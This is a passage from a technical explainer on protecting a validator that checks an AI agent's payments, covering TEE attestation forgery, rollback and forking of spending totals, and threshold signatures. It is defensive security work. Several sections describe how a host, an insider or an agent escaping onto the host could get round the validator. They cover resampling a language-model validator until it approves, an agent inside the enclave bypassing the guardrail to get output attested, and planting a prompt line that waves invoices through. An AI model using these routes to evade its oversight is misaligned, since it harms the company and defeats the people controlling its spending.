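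The AMD result matters for a validator that signs its approvals with ECDSA, because an attacker at the validator's own machine could take the approval key without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps a shared master key in SGX enclaves. They took one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, without extracting the machine's attestation key.

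The price matters because operators of TEE-based services had argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory-tapping setup at around $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The attack in that paper read the memory addresses a program used, rather than the ciphertext of its data. The new setup needs tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, a device that records electrical signals.

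At least one attack, TEE.fail, also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier (2025) includes this condition in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, which reports that the attack takes three minutes. A data centre technician with physical access but no administrator's password therefore could not carry out the attack. Someone who runs their own server has both the physical access and the kernel control it requires.

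### A fake validator with a genuine signature

Suppose the company's validator runs on a TDX machine in a guarded building, and no attacker gets near it. An attacker can still buy a different TDX server second-hand, extract its certification key, and use the key to forge an attestation on a laptop. The attestation contains the executor's nonce, the attacker's own public key, and the measurement of the company's validator, which is public if the build is reproducible.

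The executor then runs the attestation checks, and they all pass. The signature traces back to Intel because Intel certified that server, and the measurement matches because the attacker copied it. The nonce is fresh and the firmware version is current. The executor registers the attacker's public key as a genuine validator's, and the attacker can then approve any payment.

An executor that accepts every genuine Intel machine is therefore only as safe as the worst-guarded one in the world. The attacker still has to reach the executor's registration step, which a company can keep off the public internet, but an intruder in the company's network or an agent with network access may be able to do that. A key service faces the same problem if it releases the validator's stored signing key on the strength of an Intel or AMD attestation. (A stolen Intel key does not forge the attestations of AWS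 Nitro Enclaves, which AWS signs itself.)

The executor can defeat this forgery by keeping a list of the company's own processors and rejecting attestations from any others. It can identify them by chip ID, a number unique to each processor. Every major TEE has one, either in the attestation or in the maker's certificate for the key that signed it. Sakurai points out that the certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. The attacker can write anything in the attestation, but cannot get Intel to certify the second-hand server's key under the ID of the company's server.

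Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger on working systems, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. The service uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust the people who run its servers, but the team showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

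### What happens to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues used one stolen Intel key to bypass attestation for both the virtual machine and the GPU. They forged the TDX attestation and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran the workload without TEE protection, and the checks still passed.

The attack works without breaking the GPU. The GPU's attestation shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but in the deployments attacked, the executor's counterpart had to rely on software in the virtual machine to link that GPU to the virtual machine. A forged TDX attestation lets an attacker replace that software with anything. The demonstration used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary containers under TDX, and two applications built with it, one of them a front end for a language model.

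GPU attestation adds useful evidence about the model's hardware only if the processor's attestation is sound. A company that uses a language model as its validator should therefore put the processor's chip ID on the executor's list before it addresses the GPU.

### Whose problem is a physical attack?

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 publication, which said that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer machines. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD considers these attacks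 out of scope.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, although Intel and AMD designed them for data centres whose operators provide physical security. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is.

Whether the makers' exclusion is acceptable depends on where the validator runs.

Physical attacks are mostly impractical in a large cloud provider's building. An outsider would have to get past the guards, find the one machine among thousands that runs the validator, attach a device to its memory and control its kernel. Few thieves would do all that over a $10,000 daily limit. But the company must then trust the provider's locks and staff more than the phrase "the provider cannot read your data" suggests.

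The researchers are right about an operator's own server. But if a supplier runs the validator for a customer, the supplier controls both the machine and its kernel. An attestation from that machine is then weak evidence that the supplier hasn't altered the validator, if the supplier is willing to spend $1,000 on an attack.

An insider with administrator access can copy the validator's memory remotely if it runs without a TEE. A TEE means they have to open a machine and leave a device in it for a while, which cameras and access logs may record. The attack takes two people if technicians have no administrator password and administrators have no key to the room. A TEE gives much less protection in a small company where one person has both. A dishonest vendor could also fit a Battering RAM interposer before delivery, and it would pass the startup check.

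These weaknesses will not be fixed soon in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that the encryption engine cannot be altered by updating the microcode, the low-level program inside a processor that defines how its instructions work. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

Intel says that a cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, gives additional protection against address-redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode stores a check value with the data so that the processor can detect changes to memory. It probably won't stop TEE.fail, which uses a passive interposer that reads memory without changing it. Arm has also designed a TEE for confidential virtual machines, but Sakurai had to test on an emulator because no production hardware was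 available.

### Attacks from software alone

A remote intruder who takes over the host, or an AI agent that breaks out onto it, cannot install an interposer but can run a malicious hypervisor. TEE makers explicitly promise protection against a malicious hypervisor, so a successful software attack is a failure by their own standard.

CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. A processor holds new values in a fast cache before it writes them to main memory. CacheWarp used a faulty instruction to discard the new values before they were written, so the processor went back to using the old ones. An attacker could use this to erase the $2,400 that the payments validator had just added to the day's total.

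The Heckler attack (2024) abused interrupts, the signals that make an operating system stop and deal with an event. The hypervisor normally delivers interrupts to the virtual machine, and by sending false ones it could make the virtual machine's own interrupt handlers corrupt the programs running there. According to the timeline, Heckler and another attack, TDXdown, also affect Intel's TDX.

CVE-2024-56161, made public in February 2025, was a flaw in AMD's check on microcode updates. Google's researchers found that the check used an insecure hash, so an attacker could get a processor to accept malicious microcode. The flaw is more serious than a bug in one instruction because every protection in a TEE relies on instructions doing what their maker intended. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes its effect as complete subversion of the microcode root of trust.

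Other attacks read secrets without changing anything. Shen and Qin's survey covers attacks in which the hypervisor runs a virtual machine one instruction at a time, or infers secrets from performance counters and power readings. A hypervisor could also exploit deterministic encryption by watching ciphertext in memory, without an interposer. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext and isolate the performance counters, which limits the attacks that rely on them.

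The survey also covers BadAML, an attack that exploited a gap in what the TEE measures. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it configuration tables that describe the hardware and may contain small programs. The launch measurement leaves out these tables, so a malicious host could put its own code into the guest's kernel without causing attestation to fail.

### Fabricked, and what a firmware minimum can fix

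*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) breaks SEV-SNP through Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. A malicious host can misconfigure the network's routing during startup, so that the secure co-processor, a small separate processor that sets up the protection, continues as if the protection were in place when it is not. The host can then read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack needs no physical access and worked every time.

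For the payments validator, this would mean that an administrator could take the signing key and raise the limit while the executor saw nothing wrong. However, AMD had released firmware fixes between late November and mid-December 2025, months before the researchers went public in April. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the lowest firmware value that an attestation should contain for each processor series:

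| Processor series | Minimum SNP firmware value |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, with a specified mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 |

Requiring a minimum firmware version works because AMD derives the attestation key from both the chip and the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new.

New flaws are still being found. In February, AMD (2026) listed another group, including one with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 that could let a privileged attacker enable a debug interface. AMD and third parties found the flaws in audits, and AMD supplied firmware fixes. StackWarp, another attack from 2026, could redirect a program inside the virtual machine by exploiting poor coordination between the two threads that share a processor core. Someone therefore has to be responsible for reading the bulletins and raising the executor's minimum values, just as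 someone has to maintain the policy.

### When the firmware version itself can be forged

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack that defeats the minimum on AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) series, the oldest processors with SEV-SNP.

The processor contains a secret root seed, unique to the chip. To make an attestation key, it hashes the seed repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes. In simplified form:

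seed₂₅₅ = root seed

seedᵢ₋₁ = H(seedᵢ)

Firmware version 20 receives seed₂₀. It can hash this seed repeatedly to get seed₁₉ and every older value, but it can't reverse the hash to get seed₂₁. A flaw in version 20 therefore doesn't help an attacker pretend to run version 21. This depends on the root seed staying secret, because anyone who has it can compute the key for any version.

Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from AMD's secure co-processor. They first ran their own code on the co-processor by exploiting a flaw in its permanent startup code. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. They then exploited weak protection of the fuses that store the seed. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which the server's remote management interface can provide. The attacker can then forge an attestation from that chip for any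 firmware version, including one with all of AMD's fixes.

AMD published a security brief about the startup flaw but told Shen and Qin that the weakness in the fuses needed no action. It argued that an attacker must first exploit the startup flaw, which AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because AMD's versioned keys are meant to keep customers safe when somebody breaks old firmware, and here breaking old firmware is enough to break the key system. AMD also can't patch the startup code on chips it has already sold, since that code is permanent.

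Shen and Qin tested only Milan (7003 series) processors and do not claim that later series have the same weakness. For a validator that guards money, the sensible course is to avoid the 7003 series altogether. An allow-list stops forgeries that use another Milan chip's seed, but it does not protect a company that distrusts its own host, because the host's administrator can attack the listed machine itself.

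### Proving who holds the machine

A company that owns its servers can build an allow-list of chip IDs in an afternoon. It reads the ID from a genuine attestation of each machine, adds it to the executor's configuration, and has the executor refuse all other chips. This is harder in a public cloud, because the virtual machine may start on any of thousands of processors whose IDs the company doesn't know. The company then needs a statement from the provider that the provider has possession of a given chip.

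Intel recommends the same thing. In its response to the attacks, it says platform owners can show which machines they control. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a format in which an owner signs a statement that it owns a specific machine. Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, that a first tool for extracting the machine identities is available.

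Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to chips from different makers. An organisation issues an ordinary digital certificate for each chip ID, and the executor compares that ID with the one in the attestation. The scheme uses the chip ID because attestation keys change with every security update, so a certificate for the key would expire each time. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX attestation, which is 36% more than the attestation check alone but still negligible for a payment. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, measured speed and did not test the scheme against a real attack.

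Other schemes try to establish the machine's location or get several organisations to confirm it. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, link the confidential virtual machine to a TPM, a separate security chip or a software version of one, for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. Sakurai's comparison covers these schemes too:

| Scheme | Who confirms the machine | Hardware | Drawback |
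|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner | SGX, TDX | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm's TEE | A prototype |
| Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | About 300 to 550 ms for a TPM signature, and attacks on the TPM |
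| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines with a registered chip ID | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site |

VLEK replaces the chip's own attestation key with one that AMD issues to a cloud provider, so a valid signature also identifies the provider. But Shen and Qin note that the chip's own key protects the VLEK when the provider delivers it. If a Milan machine's root seed has leaked, its VLEK is presumably exposed too.

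In all five schemes, the executor learns whose building the machine is in but has to trust that the building is secure. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines through poor management or a compromised supply chain. An allow-list restricts the executor to processors looked after by particular people, instead of accepting any genuine processor. This is a large improvement when those people are more trustworthy than the average owner of a second-hand server.

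### Updates, revocation and short-lived keys

Firmware minimums help against software attacks once a fix exists. They do little against an interposer, since the machine in the TEE.fail attack still had "UpToDate" status. Fixes also take time to deploy. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes a process in which all relevant parties must deploy an update before customers can use attestation to check for it. If the executor raises its minimum before the cloud provider has updated its servers, the validator fails registration and payments stop.

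Revocation cancels a stolen key, but the company has to know about the theft. The theft may go unnoticed, because a passive interposer leaves the data unchanged and the thief can remove the device afterwards. If the company finds out, it can report the machine to the maker and wait for the maker to publish the revocation. Sakurai considers it faster for the organisation to withdraw its own certificate. A company with a simple allow-list can delete the chip ID at once.

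The key in a used machine may have been stolen before the current owner acquired it. On Intel's forum, Elod, who was assessing TEE.fail for an employer, asked how to recover a TDX machine after such a theft, and whether an inspection followed by a physical seal could ensure that nobody had taken the key earlier. An inspection can't ensure this, because an attacker may have already removed the device used to take the key. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's attestation data when the machine enters service, if the maker provides a way to do this, as Intel does with SGX Factory Reset.

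Replacing the approval key every hour limits the damage if one is stolen. It does nothing by itself against someone who holds the attestation key, because they can forge a new attestation each time. Hourly replacement helps once the company has removed the stolen chip from its list, because the next registration then fails and any fake validator that registered earlier loses its approval power within the hour.

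The executor can also keep its own running total and refuse to pay more than $10,000 a day, even if further payments have been approved. A forged attestation could then cost the company at most $10,000 for each day it went unnoticed, unless the attacker had also compromised the executor.

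## What can still go wrong when the hardware holds?

Even if nobody breaks the TEE, everything the validator reads, stores or sends passes through the host. According to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a hostile host can still attack the confidentiality, integrity or freshness of data moving between the virtual machine and its devices. It can also supply a false time or predictable random numbers, and withhold processor time, memory or network bandwidth.

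Encryption removes part of the host's power over data sent to the validator. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, recommends that the enclave open its own encrypted connections and carry the certificates it trusts inside the measured image. The host then can't read or change a bank balance on its way to the validator, but it can still delay or drop it.

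### Time, pauses and randomness

The payments validator resets its running total at midnight. A host that controls the clock can move it forward a day after each $9,000 payment and get a fresh $10,000 limit every time.

The validator can prevent this by asking an outside server for a signed time and including a nonce in the request. The host can delay the reply, which makes the validator's clock run late, but it can't make the clock reach midnight early. A late clock carries a smaller risk, which is that the validator might accept an old bank balance. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which an enclave may accept expired certificates after an attacker sets its clock back.

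Nitro enclaves get their time from AWS's hypervisor, so the customer's administrators can't set it, but it can still become wrong by accident. Evervault, which runs enclaves for customers, found a significant time difference in an enclave that had been running for only two days. One customer's system rejected tokens with a five-second lifetime as "issued in the future". An approval with a very short expiry could fail for the same reason.

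The host also controls when the validator runs. It could let the validator read a balance at noon, pause it for an hour, and then let it sign an approval based on the noon figure. The approval would look fresh if the validator set the expiry time based on when it signed. The validator should therefore set the expiry time based on when it requested its evidence.

Predictable random numbers are more dangerous, because an attacker can use them to recover an ECDSA signing key. Trail of Bits advises developers using Nitro enclaves to check that the operating system uses AWS's hardware random number generator, and to mix in randomness from an outside source where convenient.

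### The same $9,000 twice

A TEE protects memory, so any data the validator needs after a restart must be kept in storage that the host controls. For example, the validator might keep the day's total in an encrypted, signed file.

1. At 8:00 the file records $0, and the host makes a copy.
2. At 10:00 the agent proposes a payment of $9,000. The validator records the new total and signs an approval.
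3. The host stops the validator, puts the 8:00 copy back and restarts the validator.
4. The agent proposes another $9,000. The validator reads a total of $0 and signs a second approval.

The company has now paid $18,000 against a limit of $10,000. Both signatures are valid, the nonces differ and the measurement is correct. Encrypting the file doesn't help, because the validator itself wrote the 8:00 copy.

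*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords. An attacker who keeps crashing the program and restoring the old count gets unlimited guesses. A running program can detect a stale file by comparing it with a hash in memory, but a crash erases the hash, and the restarted program can't tell the attack from an ordinary power failure.

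The host can also mount a forking attack by starting two copies of the validator from the same saved state and letting each approve $9,000. The executor can stop this if each copy generates its own signing key and the executor accepts only one key at a time. If both copies fetch the same stored key from a key service, the executor can't tell their signatures apart. Keeping the same key across restarts is convenient, but it prevents the executor from detecting them.

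A host that can swap files can do harm even when they are all up to date. If the validator keeps a separate encrypted total for each bank account, the host could give it the file for an unused account in place of the one that shows $9,000. Trail of Bits recommends tying each encrypted item to its purpose with an "encryption context". Here the context would be the account's name, and the enclave must choose it itself. This doesn't prevent rollback, since yesterday's file for the same account has the same context.

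The encryption may also be faulty. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in confidential-computing systems that use LUKS2, a common format for encrypted Linux disks. An attacker with access to the disk could extract confidential data and modify the contents.

### Counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only increase. Each time the validator saves the total, it increments the counter and stores the new value in the file. In the example, the 8:00 file might contain 41 and the 10:00 file 42. When the host restores the 8:00 file, the counter still reads 42, so the validator does not start.

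These counters are slow and wear out. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) puts the limit for Intel SGX at 20 increments a second. That is enough for invoices, but an agent making 10,000 small file changes would wait more than eight minutes for the counter. *CRISP* (2024) reports the same problems with the counters in TPM security chips and instead uses a protected block found in some flash storage, which is faster and lasts much longer.

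*Trust Management as a Service* avoids most of the increments by using the counter only once per start. The program checks that its saved version matches the counter, then increments the counter, which leaves the saved version one behind. Only a clean shutdown makes them match again. After a crash they still differ, so the program treats this as an attack and won't restart. A validator built this way would be fast, but a power cut would stop payments until someone intervened.

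Incrementing the counter on every save doesn't fully remove this problem. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that if an honest server crashes after the counter goes up but before the new file reaches the disk, it looks like an attacker.

A counter also belongs to one machine, which causes problems when a program in a cloud moves to another. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes how a host could exploit such a move. The program saves version 1 of its state and continues on the old machine to versions 2, 3 and 4. The new machine has no counter yet, so it creates one that starts at 1, and the program there accepts version 1 as current. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) addresses this by moving the counter values with the program and stopping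 the program if they don't load correctly.

### Copies on other machines

Another remedy is to keep copies of the validator's state on other machines. Chu and colleagues built a layer beneath the file system that sends disk writes to other machines and restores lost data after a rollback, without requiring changes to the program on top. A copy lets the validator recover the correct total and continue, whereas a counter only lets it detect the rollback and stop.

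In most of their tests, this added at most 19% overhead. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk, which had 71% throughput overhead and delays 2.7 times as long. A payments validator probably resembles the mail server more than the other workloads, because it has to save each new total before it releases the approval. If it releases the approval first, the host can crash it before the total reaches the disk. Chu and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent this, because the host hasn't rolled anything back.

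*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes a method for replicated storage that needs neither hardware counters nor durable disks. It tolerates rollbacks on any number of the machines, provided the rollbacks don't happen too often. An administrator who controls all the machines could break that condition by repeatedly restarting them together, so the company should put at least some of the copies under different administrators.

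### A ledger at the executor

The executor's own running total is also the simplest remedy for rollback of a spending limit. If the executor has already paid $9,000 at 10:00, it rejects the second $9,000 payment even if the validator has signed it. The executor needs its own storage for this total, and an attacker who controls its host could roll back that storage as well. If several executors share one limit, they also need a shared total.

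When a rule is too complicated to duplicate in the executor, each approval could carry a sequence number, and the executor would only have to store the last one. After a rollback, the validator would issue a number that the executor had already received. The executor could therefore catch any rollback that repeats an approval, without evaluating the policy itself.

For payments, the company can also ask its bank to enforce a daily limit on the account. The host can't access the bank's records, and the limit requires no new software.

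### Choosing among genuine answers

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that runs on somebody else's computer. Its system, VET, attaches to each output a proof that it came from the declared agent. For calls to an outside language model, a third party called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection and signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. A trading agent built this way took 5.8 seconds per decision, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE relayed the traffic instead.

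The proofs cover only the outputs that the host reveals. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can suppress, delay or reorder outputs, and that it can replay old proofs because the scheme does not guarantee freshness. They do not claim to have achieved the stronger property, which they call "host-independent autonomy".

This is a serious problem for a validator that contains a language model, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same proposal. Suppose it refuses a harmful payment 95% of the time. If the host submits the proposal 20 times, the chance of at least one "allow" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it gets one, the host can discard the refusals and forward the genuine approval.

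The validator should therefore record its first verdict on each proposal and return the same verdict if the proposal comes back. That record needs the same protection against rollback as the running total, so that the host cannot erase it. The agent could also reword the proposal between attempts. Translating proposals into a canonical form limits this, unless the agent can attach a free-text explanation.

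A host can also profit by delaying an approval. If an agent proposes to buy shares at a fixed price, a host that wants to trade against the company can hold the approval and release it only if the market price falls below that price. A short expiry time limits how long the host can wait.

### The right code can be wrong

Attestation identifies the code that the TEE loaded, and that code may still make bad decisions. Jin and colleagues measured this for the two guardrails in Proof-of-Guardrail:

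| Guardrail and category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3, safe content | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fact checker, non-factual claims | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fact checker, factual claims | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail caught, so Llama Guard 3 missed 46 in every 100. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, so 41 in every 100 alarms were false. F1 averages the two. A user could therefore receive valid proof that this guardrail had checked an answer, even though it catches only slightly more than half of unsafe items.

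Precision would be much worse where harmful items are rare. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11% of safe items. If 100 of 10,000 proposals were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 54 and raise about 1,090 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. These figures come from chat messages and may not carry over to payments. A rule that adds up payments and compares the total with $10,000 has no such error rate, which is a good reason to use written rules wherever they suffice.

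Jin and colleagues also warn that the guardrail has to be open-source for users to verify it, which lets a malicious developer study it. The developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until one gets through, and nobody sees the failed attempts. Their example is a financial news agent that provides a valid proof along with misleading advice. They therefore insist that proving the guardrail ran does not prove safety.

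Publishing the code does little to weaken a fixed spending limit, because knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it, but it weakens a classifier or a language model more. A company that uses its validator only internally could show the code to an auditor and keep the model and prompt from everyone else. It should still assume that a determined attacker will eventually learn how the model behaves.

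### An agent inside the validator's enclave

Proof-of-Guardrail runs the agent and the guardrail in the same enclave, which makes a flaw in that enclave more serious than it would be with separate machines. An agent that managed to execute arbitrary commands there might read the guardrail's memory or change its verdicts, whereas an agent on its own machine could still only send proposals to the guardrail.

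An agent that can run commands could probably get output attested without the guardrail checking it. The enclave runs a small attestation server that returns a signed document containing whatever data it receives. The agent's answers normally pass through the guardrail before they reach this server, but the agent could presumably send text to the server directly.

Linux can separate programs by running them under different user accounts, but Trail of Bits considers this pointless inside an enclave and advises treating the compromise of any one component as a compromise of the whole enclave. This may be too absolute, because separate accounts would slow an attacker down. However, the executor can't use an attestation to check whether the separation held.

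### Configuration that arrives after the measurement

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp shows how easily a system's behaviour can be altered while its measurement remains correct. It runs AI features such as message summaries in AMD confidential virtual machines so that Meta can't read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a pre-launch audit found 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

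In one of these, the system loaded environment variables, the settings programs read when they start, after it had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load an extra library into a program. The attacker's code would have run inside the TEE while the attestation still verified. Meta now restricts the characters these variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

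The audit also found a flaw in how WhatsApp checked AMD's firmware version. WhatsApp trusted the version in the attestation report, but compromised old firmware can report a newer version number. Meta now takes the version from the certificate that AMD signs, and the payments executor should do the same.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave written reasons. The findings are worrying for smaller companies, which are likely to make the same mistakes and have fewer people to look for them.

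An insider could make the same kind of change to a language model's prompt if the measurement leaves the prompt out, for example by adding "treat invoices marked urgent as already checked". NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the WhatsApp system, lists prompts and TEE images among the items that Meta's transparency proofs cover.

### Who may approve a new measurement

Anyone who can add a measurement to the executor's list can replace the validator, for example with a version that has a $10,000,000 limit.

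The company could try to remove this power by making the list permanent. A Trail of Bits post shows how to do this with AWS's key service. One rule releases the key only to code with a fixed measurement, and another forbids everyone from changing the rules. This makes updates and bug fixes difficult, and AWS's support staff can still restore a key's default rules. The post's author doesn't know how AWS checks the identity of someone requesting this.

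Most companies would do better to require two people from different teams to approve each new measurement. Each should build the image independently and compare the hashes before signing. A one-day waiting period would give others time to object, but the company would need a faster route for urgent security fixes, and an attacker would try to use it.

A public record makes secret changes harder. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices, and Apple publishes every production build of it in a public log. According to Unmitigated Risk, the devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. An insider could still publish a bad build, but doing so would leave evidence. Trail of Bits knows of no comparable public log for the rules on AWS keys.

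If version 3 of the validator fixes a serious bug but the executor still accepts version 2's measurement, the host can start version 2 instead. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) includes the finding "Transparency artifacts do not expire", which suggests the same danger. The company should remove each old measurement as soon as the new version is running.

### A compromised build

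Independent builds can reveal that an attacker has tampered with one build server, because the hashes will differ, but they don't detect malicious code in the source or in a library that the validator uses. Everyone who builds the image gets the same bytes, including the backdoor, and attestation then confirms that the TEE has loaded that image.

Otsuka and colleagues describe SLSA and Sigstore, which create verifiable records of how software was built or a model was trained. These records help trace a bad component and exclude unknown sources, but a trusted supplier can still ship a flaw. The most reliable protection is a validator small enough for two people to read in full, including its libraries.

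Model files can contain hidden code. The WhatsApp audit found that the system stored its models as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. The company should choose a format that contains only data and include the model file's hash in the measured image.

### When the host stops the validator

No TEE can force a host to keep running a program. Intel excludes denial of service from the threat model for TDX because the hypervisor controls the virtual machine's resources. The host can also drop only certain proposals, such as those that concern one supplier, which would look like an ordinary network fault.

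Some of the remedies above make the validator easier to stop. A counter that detects rollback turns a rollback attack into denial of service, as Chu and colleagues observe, because the validator refuses to start with an old file. An administrator then has to enter the correct total, and an attacker who can't forge an approval may be able to persuade them to enter $0 instead.

The executor blocks payments during an outage, and the pressure to override it grows with every unpaid supplier, so the company should decide in advance how to handle outages. A second validator on another provider's hardware would cover most of them if it shares the running total. The executor could also allow a small emergency budget, perhaps $1,000 a day, only for suppliers that the company has paid before. Any other payment should need an override approved by two named people, and the override should end automatically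 after a few hours. An attacker who causes an outage would then gain very little, and staff would have less reason to switch the validator off.

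## How does a threshold scheme divide the validator's authority?

A TEE makes a validator harder to compromise, but an attacker who succeeds can still approve any payment. A threshold scheme removes this single point of failure. With a 2-of-3 threshold, the payments company could run three validators, A, B and C, and have the executor pay only when at least two approve. When t of n parties must approve, any n − t + 1 of them can block an action by refusing.

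The word "threshold" covers three arrangements that people often confuse:

| Arrangement | What happens | What an attacker can target |
|---|---|---|
| Counted signatures | Each validator signs with its own key, and the executor counts the signatures | t validators, or the executor's list of keys |
| Threshold signature | Each party holds a share of one key, and t of them jointly produce one signature | t share holders, or whatever tells them to sign |
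| Vote among judges | Several programs judge the action, and a tallying program counts the verdicts and signs | Enough judges, or the tallying program |

A vote protects the decision against one bad judge, but the program that counts the votes still holds a whole signing key that somebody can steal. With a threshold signature, no single program holds the whole key, but a bad payment can still be signed if the share holders sign whatever they receive. The company needs both protections, so each validator must judge the payment and hold its own key or key share.

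### Counting separate signatures

Separate signatures are the simplest way to get both. Each validator checks the $2,400 payment and signs the same approval. The executor has a list of three public keys and pays if it finds valid signatures from two different validators. The signatures also identify who signed, so the executor can enforce a rule such as "one of the two must be the auditor's validator". However, anyone who can edit the list can add their own keys.

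Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested this kind of counting. His system deals with AI agents that have halted and may not restart themselves. Registered people must sign a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, and every signer signs the same record of the evidence and the decision. He registered three signers, Alice, Bob and Carol, and ran seven scenarios with 1,000 events each:

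| Signatures submitted | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | Accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice | 2 | Rejected, too few signatures |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | Rejected, too few signatures |
| Alice, and a forgery of Bob's | 2 | Rejected, invalid signature |
| Alice twice | 2 | Rejected, duplicate signer |

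Fernandez is right that an attacker with one key cannot take over when the rule requires two, but his experiment only shows that his program counts signatures correctly. In the forgery scenario, the attacker signs for Bob with an unrelated random key, which any working signature check rejects. The experiment doesn't test whether an attacker could steal Bob's real key or trick him into signing. Repeating the test over many events adds little evidence, because the program handles a duplicate signer the same way each time.

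The scenarios also leave out the case where two valid signatures are submitted with an invalid one. Under Fernandez's definition, this approval is valid because two of its signatures are. If a program rejected the whole approval because of the invalid signature, a single compromised validator could block every payment.

His definition of a multi-signer approval also omits the age check required for a single-signer approval, though it does rule out event numbers already accepted in the current session. These numbers serve the same purpose as the nonces in the payments example. In another of his tests, a verifier that checked single-signer approvals only for age accepted the same approval 1,000 times.

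All the signatures have to cover the same action. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) links signed tokens to get joint authorisation from two people: the first person issues a token, and the second issues another containing the first token's identifier. This keeps a clear record of who authorised what and needs no threshold cryptography. But each token has its own scope, and the listed checks cover only the signatures, the link and the session. An executor relying on these tokens would also have to check that both people had authorised the same action.

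### Splitting a secret into shares

Some executors accept only one signature from one key. A bank's software may work this way, for example, and a company may not be able to change it. The company can then divide that single key, using a method Shamir introduced in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

The method relies on a fact from school geometry: two points determine a line, but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. The company draws a line that has the value 7 at x = 0, with a randomly chosen slope of 5:

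f(x) = 7 + 5x

All the arithmetic here is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Validator A gets the value at x = 1, which is 12. Validator B gets the value at x = 2, which is 17 and reduces to 0. Validator C gets the value at x = 3, which is 22 and reduces to 5.

A and C can now recover the secret by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding the results. The weights depend only on which validators take part. For x = 1 and x = 3 they are 10 and 8:

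10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160

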